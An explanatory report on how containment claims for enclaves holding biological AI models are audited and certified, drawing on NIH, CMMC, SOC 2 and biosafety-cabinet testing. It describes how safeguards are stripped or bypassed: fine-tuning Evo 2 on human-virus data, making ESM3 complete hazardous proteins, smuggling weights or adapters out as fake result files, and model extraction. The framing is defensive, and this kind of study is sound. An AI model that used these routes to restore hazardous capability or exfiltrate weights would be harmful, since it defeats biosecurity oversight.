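# Inspecting and certifying secure computing enclaves for biological AI models

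## What a containment claim for a biological model says

A biological model is an AI model trained on genomes, proteins or similar data to predict or design biological sequences, structures or functions. Researchers use such models in work on vaccines, enzymes and gene therapies. A small number of them could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Since 2025, several groups have proposed keeping those few models, or the data behind them, inside an enclave, which is a closed computing environment where approved people can use a model or dataset that must not leave it. A containment claim is a promise the enclave's operator makes about it, for instance that nobody can copy the model out or that nobody gets in without approval. Funders, regulators and data owners have to decide whether to believe these claims, though few of them will ever see the machines.

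The word "enclave" also has a narrower meaning in computing. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses it for a processor with unique secret numbers burned in by the manufacturer, which let outsiders check what software the chip is running. A research enclave may contain such chips, but it also includes storage, cabling, staff and rules, and any of these can fail even when the chip works correctly.

### Why the safeguards sit outside the model

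Evo 2 and ESM3 are two of the best-known biological models. Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as the model behind a chatbot learns patterns in words, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), puts its training data at about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. ESM3 works on proteins and has generated a working fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known one. Researchers have also used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those phages were viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet reported producing a working new human pathogen from an AI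 design.

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 tried to limit the danger by leaving out some training data. They trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and ESM3 without viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But outsiders can make up for the missing data. One team fine-tuned Evo 2 (continued its training on a smaller, chosen dataset) with sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and the model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Other testers gave ESM3 fragments of known hazardous proteins, and it reconstructed the rest in a large fraction of attempts.

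A chatbot's developer can also train it to decline dangerous requests. That option is mostly unavailable for biological models, which, in the words of Chan and colleagues, "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request". A request to Evo 2 is a stretch of DNA for the model to continue, and a vaccine researcher and a poisoner could enter the same one. Telling them apart therefore depends on controls outside the model, which determine who may log in, what they may take away, and who reviews the records afterwards.

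A containment claim assumes that somebody still controls access to the model. Once a developer has published the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers that training produces, which together with the code make up the finished model), some version of the model will probably always be in circulation, and the developer cannot recall it. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give this as a reason to restrict access before release. Evidence from general-purpose models supports their argument. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes stripping the safeguards from several openly released models as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Open release is also common. In a survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

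### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Two proposals from early 2026 would put models or data into enclaves that inspectors could examine. The first, by Bloomfield and colleagues, sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it, with stricter controls at each successive level. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues say that is the only similarity, and that data at a given BDL does not correspond to experiments at the biosafety level with the same number.

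| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Technical controls, each level adding to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open | Monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, anomaly detection, rate limits, risk scoring, a record of stated intent |
| BDL-2 | Host range, environmental stability and similar traits in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, anomaly detection across institutions, watermarks |
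| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or drug resistance in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | Trusted research environment, confidential computing, behavioural biometrics, decoy records, real-time risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | Ways to enhance such traits beyond those of known natural viruses | Pre-screening | Provenance recording, facial recognition, federated learning across institutions |

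The enclave first appears at BDL-3, as a trusted research environment. In this existing design, used mainly for health data, researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the workbench of the All of Us programme at the US National Institutes of Health both work this way. All of Us has enrolled more than 750,000 people and does not let researchers download sensitive data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants the US government to copy that arrangement for other biological data, including data on pathogens.

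Bloomfield and colleagues set four requirements for environments that hold training data for biological models. First, the operator must classify the data by hazard and store no more of it than the project needs. Second, it must isolate the machines, block inbound internet connections and control what software users install. If models are trained inside the environment, it must also bar the export of raw weights for any model trained on high-hazard content. Third, it must check identities with more than a password and bind users and their institutions by contract. Fourth, it must screen all material for dangerous sequences, dangerous protocols and private information before it leaves the environment.

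The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) makes the standard objection to controls on training data, which is that withholding large swaths of data is impractical and likely to hinder research. The BDL proposal mostly avoids this objection, because the unrestricted BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and the rules would apply only to data not yet produced. However, Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that define the upper levels. If that approach generalises, the boundaries between levels are in the wrong places.

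The paper also describes the limits of its controls. Audit logs work only if every tool and storage system feeds them, and institutions resist the overhead. Anomaly detection lacks good records of normal behaviour to compare against. The paper's table lists confidential computing, which hides data even from the system's administrators while a program works on it, as a control for BDL-3. But the paper describes using it to mask data durably throughout a research project as an unsolved problem that may be impossible to solve. Trusted research environments have been shown to scale, but not for large AI training runs. An inspector who used the table as a checklist would therefore be looking for some controls that nobody yet knows how to build.

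### NTI's managed access framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. It sorts finished tools into four risk levels. A model that scores whether two proteins will bind is at level 1. Level 4 would include a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do.

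The evidence a user must provide depends on the level and the type of access. The framework asks less of users who reach the model through an API, an interface that takes queries and returns answers while the model stays with its host, because the host can cut them off. Someone who receives the full model can do anything with it unobserved. At level 4, the full model goes only to identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it, while API access requires a reason but no specific project. The checks for these requirements become stricter, from an institutional email address, to a video call or an identity document and evidence of scientific work, to grant papers and a conversation with a colleague who knows the project.

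For users who need the weights themselves at level 3 or 4, Carter and Butchello suggest licences that forbid sharing. They also mention a stronger option, letting users work with the weights on hosted, protected infrastructure that prevents downloading. This infrastructure is an enclave, and it is supposed to work even if the user has no intention of keeping the promise that a licence depends on.

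Hosting costs money, as several experts pointed out in interviews, and academics have little reason to pay for it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, describes a system that rewards open code and open weights and does not count a restricted release as a comparable contribution. An operator that builds an enclave only because a funder insists may well build the cheapest one that satisfies the funder.

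### Who would check the controls

Neither proposal gives anyone the job of testing whether a research environment complies with the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want a "neutral arbiter" to enforce the rules, think that self-regulating the whole process is probably inappropriate, and propose a Pathogen Data Board to write the classifications. They describe in some detail who would review a scientist's judgement that a dataset belongs at a given level. They also want Congress to fund a "compliant" trusted research environment, but they do not say who would test whether it complies.

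The NTI framework uses "verification" throughout to mean verifying users. Carter and Butchello leave cybersecurity requirements to the platform that hosts a tool, and hope that the platform can assure developers that its approach is sound. Their recommendations to funders, developers and platforms include no outside test of a platform's controls. This is a gap in an otherwise practical document, because the argument for relaxed checks on API users depends on the weights staying on the platform.

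Chan and colleagues identify the lack of any binding verification regime for model access as the gap that regulators have to fill. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building its own AI platform with tiered access. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen write that there are no off-the-shelf solutions or established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools. The closest thing to a certificate comes from medical research, where the supercomputing centre CSCS has designed locked environments for patient data. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) reports that an outside assessment and formal certification were still pending and had to be completed before production use with sensitive data.

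None of these works names a certification scheme for enclaves that hold biological models. One may exist, but the people now designing such enclaves are evidently not designing them to meet it.

### An example enclave and its four claims

A hypothetical case makes the problem concrete. A university takes a public genome model of the Evo 2 type and fine-tunes it on restricted data about viruses that infect humans, including laboratory measurements of how variants behave. The data belongs at BDL-3 and the resulting model plausibly at NTI's level 4. The university keeps the model in an enclave, lets outside scientists apply to use it, and makes four claims:

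1. The weights cannot leave.
2. Only approved people reach the model.
3. Every output is checked before release.
4. The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed.

Four parties have a stake in these sentences. The university is the operator. An assessor examines the enclave and reports on it. An accreditor checks and licenses assessors so that reports from different assessors mean roughly the same thing. The relying party is whoever acts on the report, such as the agency that funded the fine-tuning or the laboratory that supplied the viral data and wants to know where it has gone.

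A relying party's confidence in a claim depends on two steps. First, the operator puts a control in place, which is a technical or human measure meant to make the claim true. Then someone gathers evidence about the control. For the third claim, the control might be a trained reviewer who opens every file in a queue before it is released. The evidence might be the reviewer's records, or the result of a test in which an assessor slips a forbidden file into the queue.

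A control can fail because it is badly designed or because it is badly operated. If the design is bad, the claim would be false even if everything worked. For example, a firewall that blocks all incoming connections from the internet could run perfectly and still not stop a program inside from opening a connection outwards. A well-designed file review can also fail in operation, as when a reviewer with 400 files waiting approves them unopened. An assessor can find the firewall's flaw by reading a document, but can't learn from a description of the review procedure whether the reviewer opened the files.

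### Why the wording decides what anyone can test

All four claims are too vague to test. Suppose the university's website states the first as "Model weights are held in a secure environment with appropriate safeguards against removal." An assessor could inspect the building for a month and find nothing that contradicts this. Even if a researcher walked out with a copy, the university could reply that the safeguards had been appropriate to the risk as it understood it at the time.

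AI companies already write vague safety commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Phrases like "as appropriate" and "may consider" recurred at the points that mattered most, and the researchers concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Their criteria include measurable indicators of whether each safeguard works, with thresholds fixed in advance.

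A version of the first claim that meets that standard is longer and duller:

> No one using a researcher account can transfer the fine-tuned weights, an adapter, a training checkpoint or a backup of any of these to a machine outside the enclave, whether by network, removable drive or the output queue. Two administrators acting together can do so, and every attempt raises an alert within five minutes. No researcher account can send out more than 50 megabytes a day in total.

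An assessor can test a claim that states specifically what the enclave prevents. She can log in as a researcher and try to send a harmless dummy file to an outside server, plug in a drive, or rename a checkpoint as a table of results and submit it for release. She can also ask one administrator to attempt a copy alone, and time the alert. If the dummy file arrives, the claim is false, which would be open to dispute if the claim had promised only "appropriate" protection.

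The list of files in that wording matters because a daily cap protects small files for less time than large ones. If the full weights occupy 80 gigabytes, a thief who got past the other barriers would need 1,600 days, more than four years, to smuggle them out at 50 megabytes a day. But the university may have fine-tuned the model by training an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how the public base model behaves. If the adapter is 200 megabytes, the thief could smuggle it out in four days and download the rest of the model publicly. A claim that mentioned only "the model weights" would let an assessor test the cap against the 80-gigabyte file and pass it.

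A precise claim also lets a funder see what the university is not promising and decide whether to accept those gaps. Under this claim, two administrators who conspire can still take the weights, and a user might send enough queries to train an imitation of the model on the answers, an attack known as model extraction.

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms have dealt with claims of this kind for much longer, and three of their practices serve as precedents. Specialist testers certify biological safety cabinets, the ventilated enclosures in which staff handle infectious material. Commissioning teams test a whole containment facility before anyone works in it, including how it behaves when parts fail. Government inspectors visit US laboratories that possess select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal control list. Judd notes that the select agent programme governs the physical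 agents but leaves many of their genetic sequences in public databases.

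## Declarations, document audits and paper compliance

Few funders can send someone to test an enclave, so most start with documents. The cheapest to produce is a self-assessment. The university's own staff go through a published list of security requirements, decide which ones the enclave meets, and ask a senior official to sign a declaration that it complies. US agencies call this declaration an attestation, a word computer scientists also use for a cryptographic proof from a chip.

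An outside auditor can then read the policies, network diagrams and security plan behind the declaration and judge whether the controls would work if staff applied them as written. For a higher fee, the auditor can also request records of the controls in use, such as six months of login approvals, and examine a sample.

American technology companies often buy such an audit in the form of a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under the rules of the AICPA, its professional body. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout. A Type I audit could miss the reviewer who approves 400 waiting files unopened, because the auditor would read the review procedure and might well approve of it. A Type II auditor would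 pick some of the released files and look for evidence that somebody had opened them.

Sampling is a weak way to find rare failures. If a reviewer leaves 10% of files unopened, an auditor who picks 25 files at random has a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. If the reviewer leaves only 2% unopened, that chance falls to 40%, and a thief needs only one unopened file if it is the right one. Both figures assume that the records show which files the reviewer skipped.

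ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its certificate covers the management process, meaning whether an organisation finds its security risks, chooses controls for them and corrects failures. A certification body reads the documents, checks that staff follow them, and returns for a shorter audit in each year of a three-year certificate. The organisation decides which systems the certificate covers and states in writing which of the standard's listed controls it has left out. A university could therefore hold a valid certificate for its payroll system even if no auditor had ever examined its enclave.

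### The NIH declaration

The closest biological case involves human genomes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds repositories of genetic data from research volunteers, and scientists must apply to use them. Since 25 January 2025, scientists signing or renewing an agreement to download this data have had to declare that the computers holding it comply with the standard NIST SP 800-171.

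The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the standard for outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. The widely used second revision has 110 requirements on matters such as access, audit logs, encryption and staff training. According to CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres, the standard mainly affected universities with Defense Department and NASA contracts until NIH adopted it.

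NIH's rules already cover some biological models. UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* explains that NIH treats a generative model trained on this data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Scientists may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. UCSF requires them to store derived data in systems that meet the same standard. For such a model, the declaration is in effect a claim that its weights are contained. NIH's rules would not cover the example enclave, because that university's restricted data comes from viruses.

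NIH (2024) wrote that "all users must attest their institution is compliant" with NIST SP 800-171, but its answers at two webinars were less strict. According to the University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*, which compiles those answers, a scientist may sign if the institution has assessed itself and has either put the controls in place or written a plan of action. The plan lists the requirements the institution has yet to meet and what it will do about them. The institution keeps the plan rather than sending it to NIH, which sets no deadline and asks only for progress "without unreasonable delay".

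Scientists applying to a repository such as dbGaP tick the same box whether their university meets all 110 requirements or meets 40 and has a plan for the other 70. NIH therefore cannot tell from the declaration whether the university has encrypted its servers.

NIH had reason to be lenient, because many careful institutions would have lost access to data, along with the careless ones, if it had insisted on full compliance from the first day. In October 2025, nine months after the rule took effect, Wake Forest CTSI told researchers in *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) that more than 25 internal teams were still working on the 110 controls. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist in Louisville who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from a study of adolescents. His group had no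 compliant servers and lost access to the study's data for two months. According to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), NIH refused universities' request for more time but let them "deviate" from individual controls under certain conditions.

Some universities require more than a self-assessment. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* requires certain research facilities to pass an annual internal review and an outside review every three years, and to show the documents to the university's security office before WashU declares anything to NIH. A WashU declaration about one of those facilities is therefore better evidence than one backed only by a self-assessment.

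### How NIH checks the declarations

Before 2025, NIH rarely checked compliance with its security rules, which were looser then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that NIH did not proactively audit whether users had put specific measures such as encryption in place. NIH looked at an institution's controls only when it had reason to suspect an incident.

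NIH gave GAO details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite a database, which GAO did not count as security violations, and seven were security breaches such as compromised servers. NIH learned of the violations from users' annual and closing reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. In fiscal year 2023 alone, scientists made about 47,200 requests for restricted data. The low number of violations could mean that almost everyone complied or, as GAO worried, that NIH seldom heard about those who did not.

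NIH has since set common security standards for the repositories themselves, in a September 2025 notice (NIH, 2025). The declaration applied only to genomic repositories at first. From 25 February 2026, it applies to downloads from every controlled-access repository that NIH designates, according to the USC Department of Contracts and Grants' *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026).

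Jacobs (2026) explains in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* that NIH staff now review evidence from the repositories and mark it Complete, Needs Revision or Ongoing. Jacobs tells the universities that download the data to comply with the standard, but describes no similar review of their evidence. NIH's chief information officer, Falvella (2026), writes in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* that the agency conducts "regular audits", but does not say whom it audits. According to UCSF, universities do not currently have to submit their compliance documents, though NIH may ask for them in future.

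GAO has nevertheless marked as implemented its recommendation that NIH monitor users. GAO cites the new requirements for logging, auditing and identity checks, which NIH plans to use as an audit trail. This seems generous, because a repository's log can show who downloaded a dataset and when, but contains nothing about the server where the dataset went.

The main deterrent to false declarations is the penalty for making them. NIH told webinar audiences that scientists and institutions could face compliance action for misleading statements. That threat matters most to institutions that expect someone to check what they declare.

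### CMMC and its 110-point score

The US Defense Department has gone further with the same standard. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many contractors that hold sensitive information will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, who reads documents, interviews staff and tests some controls. A certificate lasts three years, and a company official must reaffirm compliance each year. The department began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, at first requiring mostly self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside assessors for a year later. The University of Kentucky says NIH does not plan to require this kind of certificate.

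Self-assessors and outside assessors use the same scoring system. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the department thinks the gap could cause. A contractor that met no requirements would score −203. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate if nearly all its unmet requirements are worth one point each. It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

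Suppose the example enclave's firewall blocks every route out except the output queue, and the university has met all the requirements except one, because it has no rule about which kinds of file may pass through the queue. A researcher can label a piece of the adapter as a table of results, and the queue will forward it. NIST SP 800-171 requires an organisation to control where protected information flows, but that requirement is worth one point, so the enclave still scores 109 out of 110.

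A second university controls its queue properly but has neglected staff training, and it fails two requirements worth 5 points each, for a score of 100. A funder that ranked the two by score would choose the first, whose enclave leaks. CMMC would also allow the first university a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix the queue, but a thief could smuggle out the adapter in four days, even under the daily cap.

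The Defense Department chose its scoring weights for ordinary contractors' networks, where poor training may do more damage than a loose rule about file transfers. Priorities are different for an enclave for a biological model. The requirement to protect logs from alteration, which the university's fourth claim depends on, is also worth only one point. The standard doesn't cover screening outputs for dangerous sequences, so an enclave could omit that step and still score 110. A funder could ask for the list of unmet requirements, which would be more informative than the total. An earlier revision of NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* told organisations to give the responsible agency their security plan and plans of action on request.

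### The Delve affair

Paper compliance means that an organization's records satisfy a standard but the controls they describe are absent or do not work. The crudest cause is fraud. In March 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, of faking compliance for hundreds of companies.

In *Delve*, a group calling itself DeepDelver accuses the company of giving customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and of writing conclusions for auditors who signed without checking. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group worked from a leaked spreadsheet and found 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports nearly identical, down to grammatical errors. It also reports an allegation that draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

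Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what its accusers call pre-filled evidence is a set of standard templates.

Templates could explain a lot of the repetition. Companies that use the same software to run similar cloud services will have similar controls, and their auditors might describe those controls in the same words. But templates cannot explain why an auditor would reach a conclusion before seeing any evidence, so that allegation is much more serious if true.

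A weaker source, the compliance vendor Captain Compliance's blog post *The Delve Scandal*, further alleges that all 259 of the Type II reports examined recorded no security incidents and no personnel changes. If each company independently had a 95% chance of such an uneventful period, the chance that all 259 had one would be about 1 in 590,000. A relying party with only one report could not have noticed this pattern, because a single clean report looks normal.

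None of these accounts mentions a finding by a court or regulator. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, describes the case as still unfolding and says nobody can tell how common such practices are. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has left the start-up programme Y Combinator, but that does not settle whether the reports were false. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has given reviewers general guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work, which is not a finding about Delve.

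In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that firms were signing SOC reports within days or weeks, and that auditors who took referrals from platforms promising good results could lose their independence. Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors, which experiments have shown can bias what auditors report.

### Paper compliance without forged records

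Records that nobody forged can still mislead a relying party if they cover the wrong system. The US government alleged that in December 2020 Georgia Tech gave the Defense Department a score of 98 for its whole campus, although it had no campus-wide computer system. The government said the score described a "fictitious" environment and that one of the university's laboratories was doing defence research without antivirus software. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle the case in 2025, without any finding of liability. In the example enclave, a score could similarly cover the university's main computing cluster but leave out the server that stores backups of the weights.

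Records also go out of date. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the real figure was −142. The company left the old score in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The Department of Justice announced in March 2025 that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

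Whistleblowers brought both cases. The settlements show that a self-assessed score can be wrong by most of the scale and can stay on record for almost a year after the company learns that it is wrong. Such settlements cannot show how many declared scores are wrong, because undetected false scores do not lead to lawsuits.

A SOC 2 Type II report has a milder version of the same problem, because its observation period ends before anyone reads it. According to Mondaq's analysis, readers should ask what has changed since then. A report on the six months to December provides little evidence about an enclave that replaced its storage system the following March.

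The hardest problem to find in documents is a control that exists but does not work. The All of Us workbench, which Judd wants to copy for pathogen data, had such a control. Auditors from the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) visited the operator in March 2024 and tested its ban on downloads. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a researcher who tried to download detailed participant data saw a warning that this was prohibited, with a box just below it to certify that the download would follow the programme's policies. If the researcher ticked the box, the download went ahead.

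The auditors showed that such a download was possible but did not check whether anyone had made one. The operator confirmed that nothing in the system would have stopped it, explaining that the workbench could not identify the type of data a user was downloading and so could not block sensitive data.

A document auditor could have missed this flaw, which became obvious only when somebody pressed the download button. The programme had a written policy against downloads, an on-screen warning and a certificate from each user who proceeded. The operator also had working controls for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and system monitoring.

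HHS OIG also found an error in the paperwork. With NIH's agreement, the operator had classed its systems as moderate risk and chosen its security controls accordingly, although the health department's security office had already decided that systems holding genomic data should count as high risk. NIH knew of the office's concerns but had not passed them on. The operator could therefore have met every requirement on its list and still lacked controls that the data needed. HHS OIG closed all five of its recommendations as implemented in April 2026. The recommendation on downloads asked for "a control or compensating control", so the remedy may be something other than blocking them.

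### The Nimrod Review and the case for documents

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel leaking onto a hot air pipe. A year earlier, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, a set of documents meant to identify every serious hazard and show that someone had dealt with it.

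Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the actual case had assumed the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the documents as a formality. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete when about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave wrote that the military's system of safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

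The Nimrod documents were worse than useless because the ministry believed them. If officials had known that nobody had examined the pipes, they might have sent an engineer to look. A funder can make the same mistake if it cancels a test of an enclave because it trusts a declaration.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter, easier to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them risk cases, since a writer who sets out to describe risks is less likely to assume there are none.

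A good argument for also keeping documents in enclave inspections is that nobody can plan a test without them. An assessor who wants to try sending a dummy file out of a university's enclave must first know which machines hold the weights, where the backups are, which routes lead out and who can approve a transfer. She can look for this in the system security plan, which Purdue University's *Security Practices and Processes* describes as an overview of the requirements, the controls in place or planned, and the responsibilities of everyone with access. If the plan omits the backup server, she will probably not test it. If she finds the server anyway, by scanning the network or asking a technician, she has discovered a serious fault before sending any dummy files.

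Reviewing documents is also the easiest way to catch a bad design, such as a firewall that ignores outgoing connections. But even if the configuration file shows that the firewall blocks traffic in both directions, the assessor still has to check whether the machine in the server room is running that configuration.

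## How laboratories test cabinets and commission containment facilities

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes cannot rely on documents either. A ventilation plan can show air flowing into a cabinet, but it will not show a slipping fan belt or a torn filter seal. Technicians therefore measure the air with instruments. They have done this long enough to have standard methods, pass marks and some data on how often the equipment fails.

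A scientist using a biological safety cabinet works with her arms through a gap below its glass front. In a Class II cabinet, the most common kind, fans draw room air in through the gap at around half a metre per second, so that droplets from her cultures do not drift out towards her face. A second stream of air flows down over the work surface to keep the cultures clean. Air passes through a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibres that traps nearly all fine particles, before it leaves the cabinet or flows back over the work. According to Caltech's *Biosafety Cabinet Certification Quality Control Program* (2023), a Type A cabinet recirculates about 70% of its air and returns the rest to the room. Type B cabinets send their exhaust outdoors through a duct.

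The downward and inward streams of air have to stay in balance. If the downward stream is too strong, some of it can spill out through the gap and carry microbes with it.

### The type test

The main US standard for these cabinets is NSF/ANSI 49. NSF, a standards organisation, wrote it after three federal health agencies asked for one, according to NSF's *Improving Lab Safety*. The standard begins with a type test, a full test of one example of a design before the manufacturer sells it. Lab Manager's *The Need for Field Certification of Biosafety Cabinets* lists more than a dozen parts of the type test, including electrical safety and vibration, and describes the tests with bacterial spores as the most important for containment.

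Testers spray spores of *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless bacterium, in or around the cabinet and track where they go. If the testers release the spores inside, almost none should reach samplers placed where the operator would sit. Other versions check whether spores from the room reach the cultures, and whether spores from one side of the work surface reach the other. This is a surrogate challenge, a test that exposes a barrier to something harmless in place of the hazard and measures what gets through.

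European manufacturers can use a chemical instead. Parks, Hookway and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors on the Performance*, describe the method, which the European standard treats as equivalent to the bacterial test. The tester puts a dummy arm through the gap, because a real arm would disturb the air. A spinning disc inside the cabinet throws out a fine mist of potassium iodide, while four samplers about 15 centimetres outside the gap draw air through membranes. The tester then soaks the membranes in palladium chloride, which turns each droplet into a visible brown dot, and counts the dots. The count gives a score called the operator protection factor:

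> operator protection factor = 6,200,000 ÷ number of dots

The British pass mark is 100,000, so a cabinet can pass with up to 62 dots. A cabinet that produced 6,200 dots would score only 1,000 and fail. The tester gets the result straight after the run, whereas bacterial colonies need 24 hours to grow.

### Field certification

A type test covers one cabinet in a test room. Field certification is a shorter test of each installed cabinet. Under NSF/ANSI 49, technicians do not release spores in a customer's laboratory. They check that the air moves as it did in the type-tested cabinet, and infer that the installed one will contain microbes equally well. Caltech requires four tests:

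1. **Downflow velocity.** The technician holds an anemometer, which measures air speed, at points no more than six inches apart across the inside of the cabinet. The average should match the value the manufacturer set for that model.
2. **Inflow velocity.** She seals a hood over the gap and takes five readings of the air flowing in. Alternatively, she measures the air leaving the exhaust filter, or lowers the window to three inches and measures the air speed in the slot. The minimum is 0.51 metres per second for a Type A2 cabinet and 0.38 for a Type A1.
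3. **Smoke pattern.** She releases smoke around the gap and inside the cabinet. It must flow inwards along the whole edge and downwards inside, with no dead spots, and none may escape.
4. **Filter leak scan.** She feeds an oil mist to one side of each HEPA filter and moves a photometer across the other side and around the seals to detect particles that get through.

The filter scan is a surrogate challenge, but it tests only the filters. None of the four tests measures how many particles escape through the opening in front of the operator.

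A cabinet needs field certification before its first use, at least once a year, and after any repair or move. Moving a cabinet can break the seals around its filters, and a scientist probably wouldn't notice. If a laboratory keeps equipment inside a cabinet, Caltech wants the cabinet to pass certification with the equipment in place.

Caltech also checks the testers. Each technician must be personally accredited by NSF, even if their company is accredited, and the instruments must be calibrated every year. The report must include the raw readings. University staff may watch the tests and record when the technician fills in the certification sticker, presumably to catch anyone who does so before testing.

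NSF has accredited technicians since 1993. Candidates take a written and a practical examination and need at least 80% to pass. NSF reports that candidates often misread turbulence in the smoke test. In the filter scan, they have to find leaks in both the filter material and its gasket without scratching the filter, because a scratch can cause a leak.

### What 1,803 test records show

Field tests find many faults. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of biological safety cabinets*, analysed 1,803 records from annual tests of 360 Class II cabinets in 52 Beijing hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Only 70.4% of the records showed a pass on every measure. The failure rates below come from the paper's counts and use Chinese pass marks, which differ somewhat from those in NSF/ANSI 49.

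| Test | Pass mark | Records that failed | What a failure affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downflow velocity | 0.25 to 0.50 m/s | 20.9% | Cultures, and containment if the streams lose balance |
| Inflow velocity | At least 0.50 m/s | 16.3% | Containment |
| Filter leak | At most 0.01% (0.005% for Type B exhaust filters) | 12.0% | Containment or cultures, depending on the filter |
| Smoke pattern | Even downward flow, no escape | 0% | Containment |
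| Air cleanliness | ISO Class 5 | 0% | Cultures |
| Lighting | At least 650 lux | 14.6% | Comfort |
| Noise | At most 67 decibels | 4.6% | Comfort |

The overall failure rate mixes dangerous faults with minor ones. Dim lighting may tire the operator, but it does not let microbes out, and Caltech recommends the lighting and noise tests without requiring them. Most of the failures in Beijing were more serious. Of the 533 records that failed, 377 did so on downflow, so at most 156, or 9% of all records, failed only on lighting or noise.

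Every record passed the smoke test, including the 294 that failed on inflow. Smoke shows the direction of the air and not its speed, so a weak inward flow may still have looked correct. Or the technicians may have misread the smoke, as NSF's candidates often do. The data are consistent with either explanation, but a laboratory that used only smoke would have missed all 294 weak inflows.

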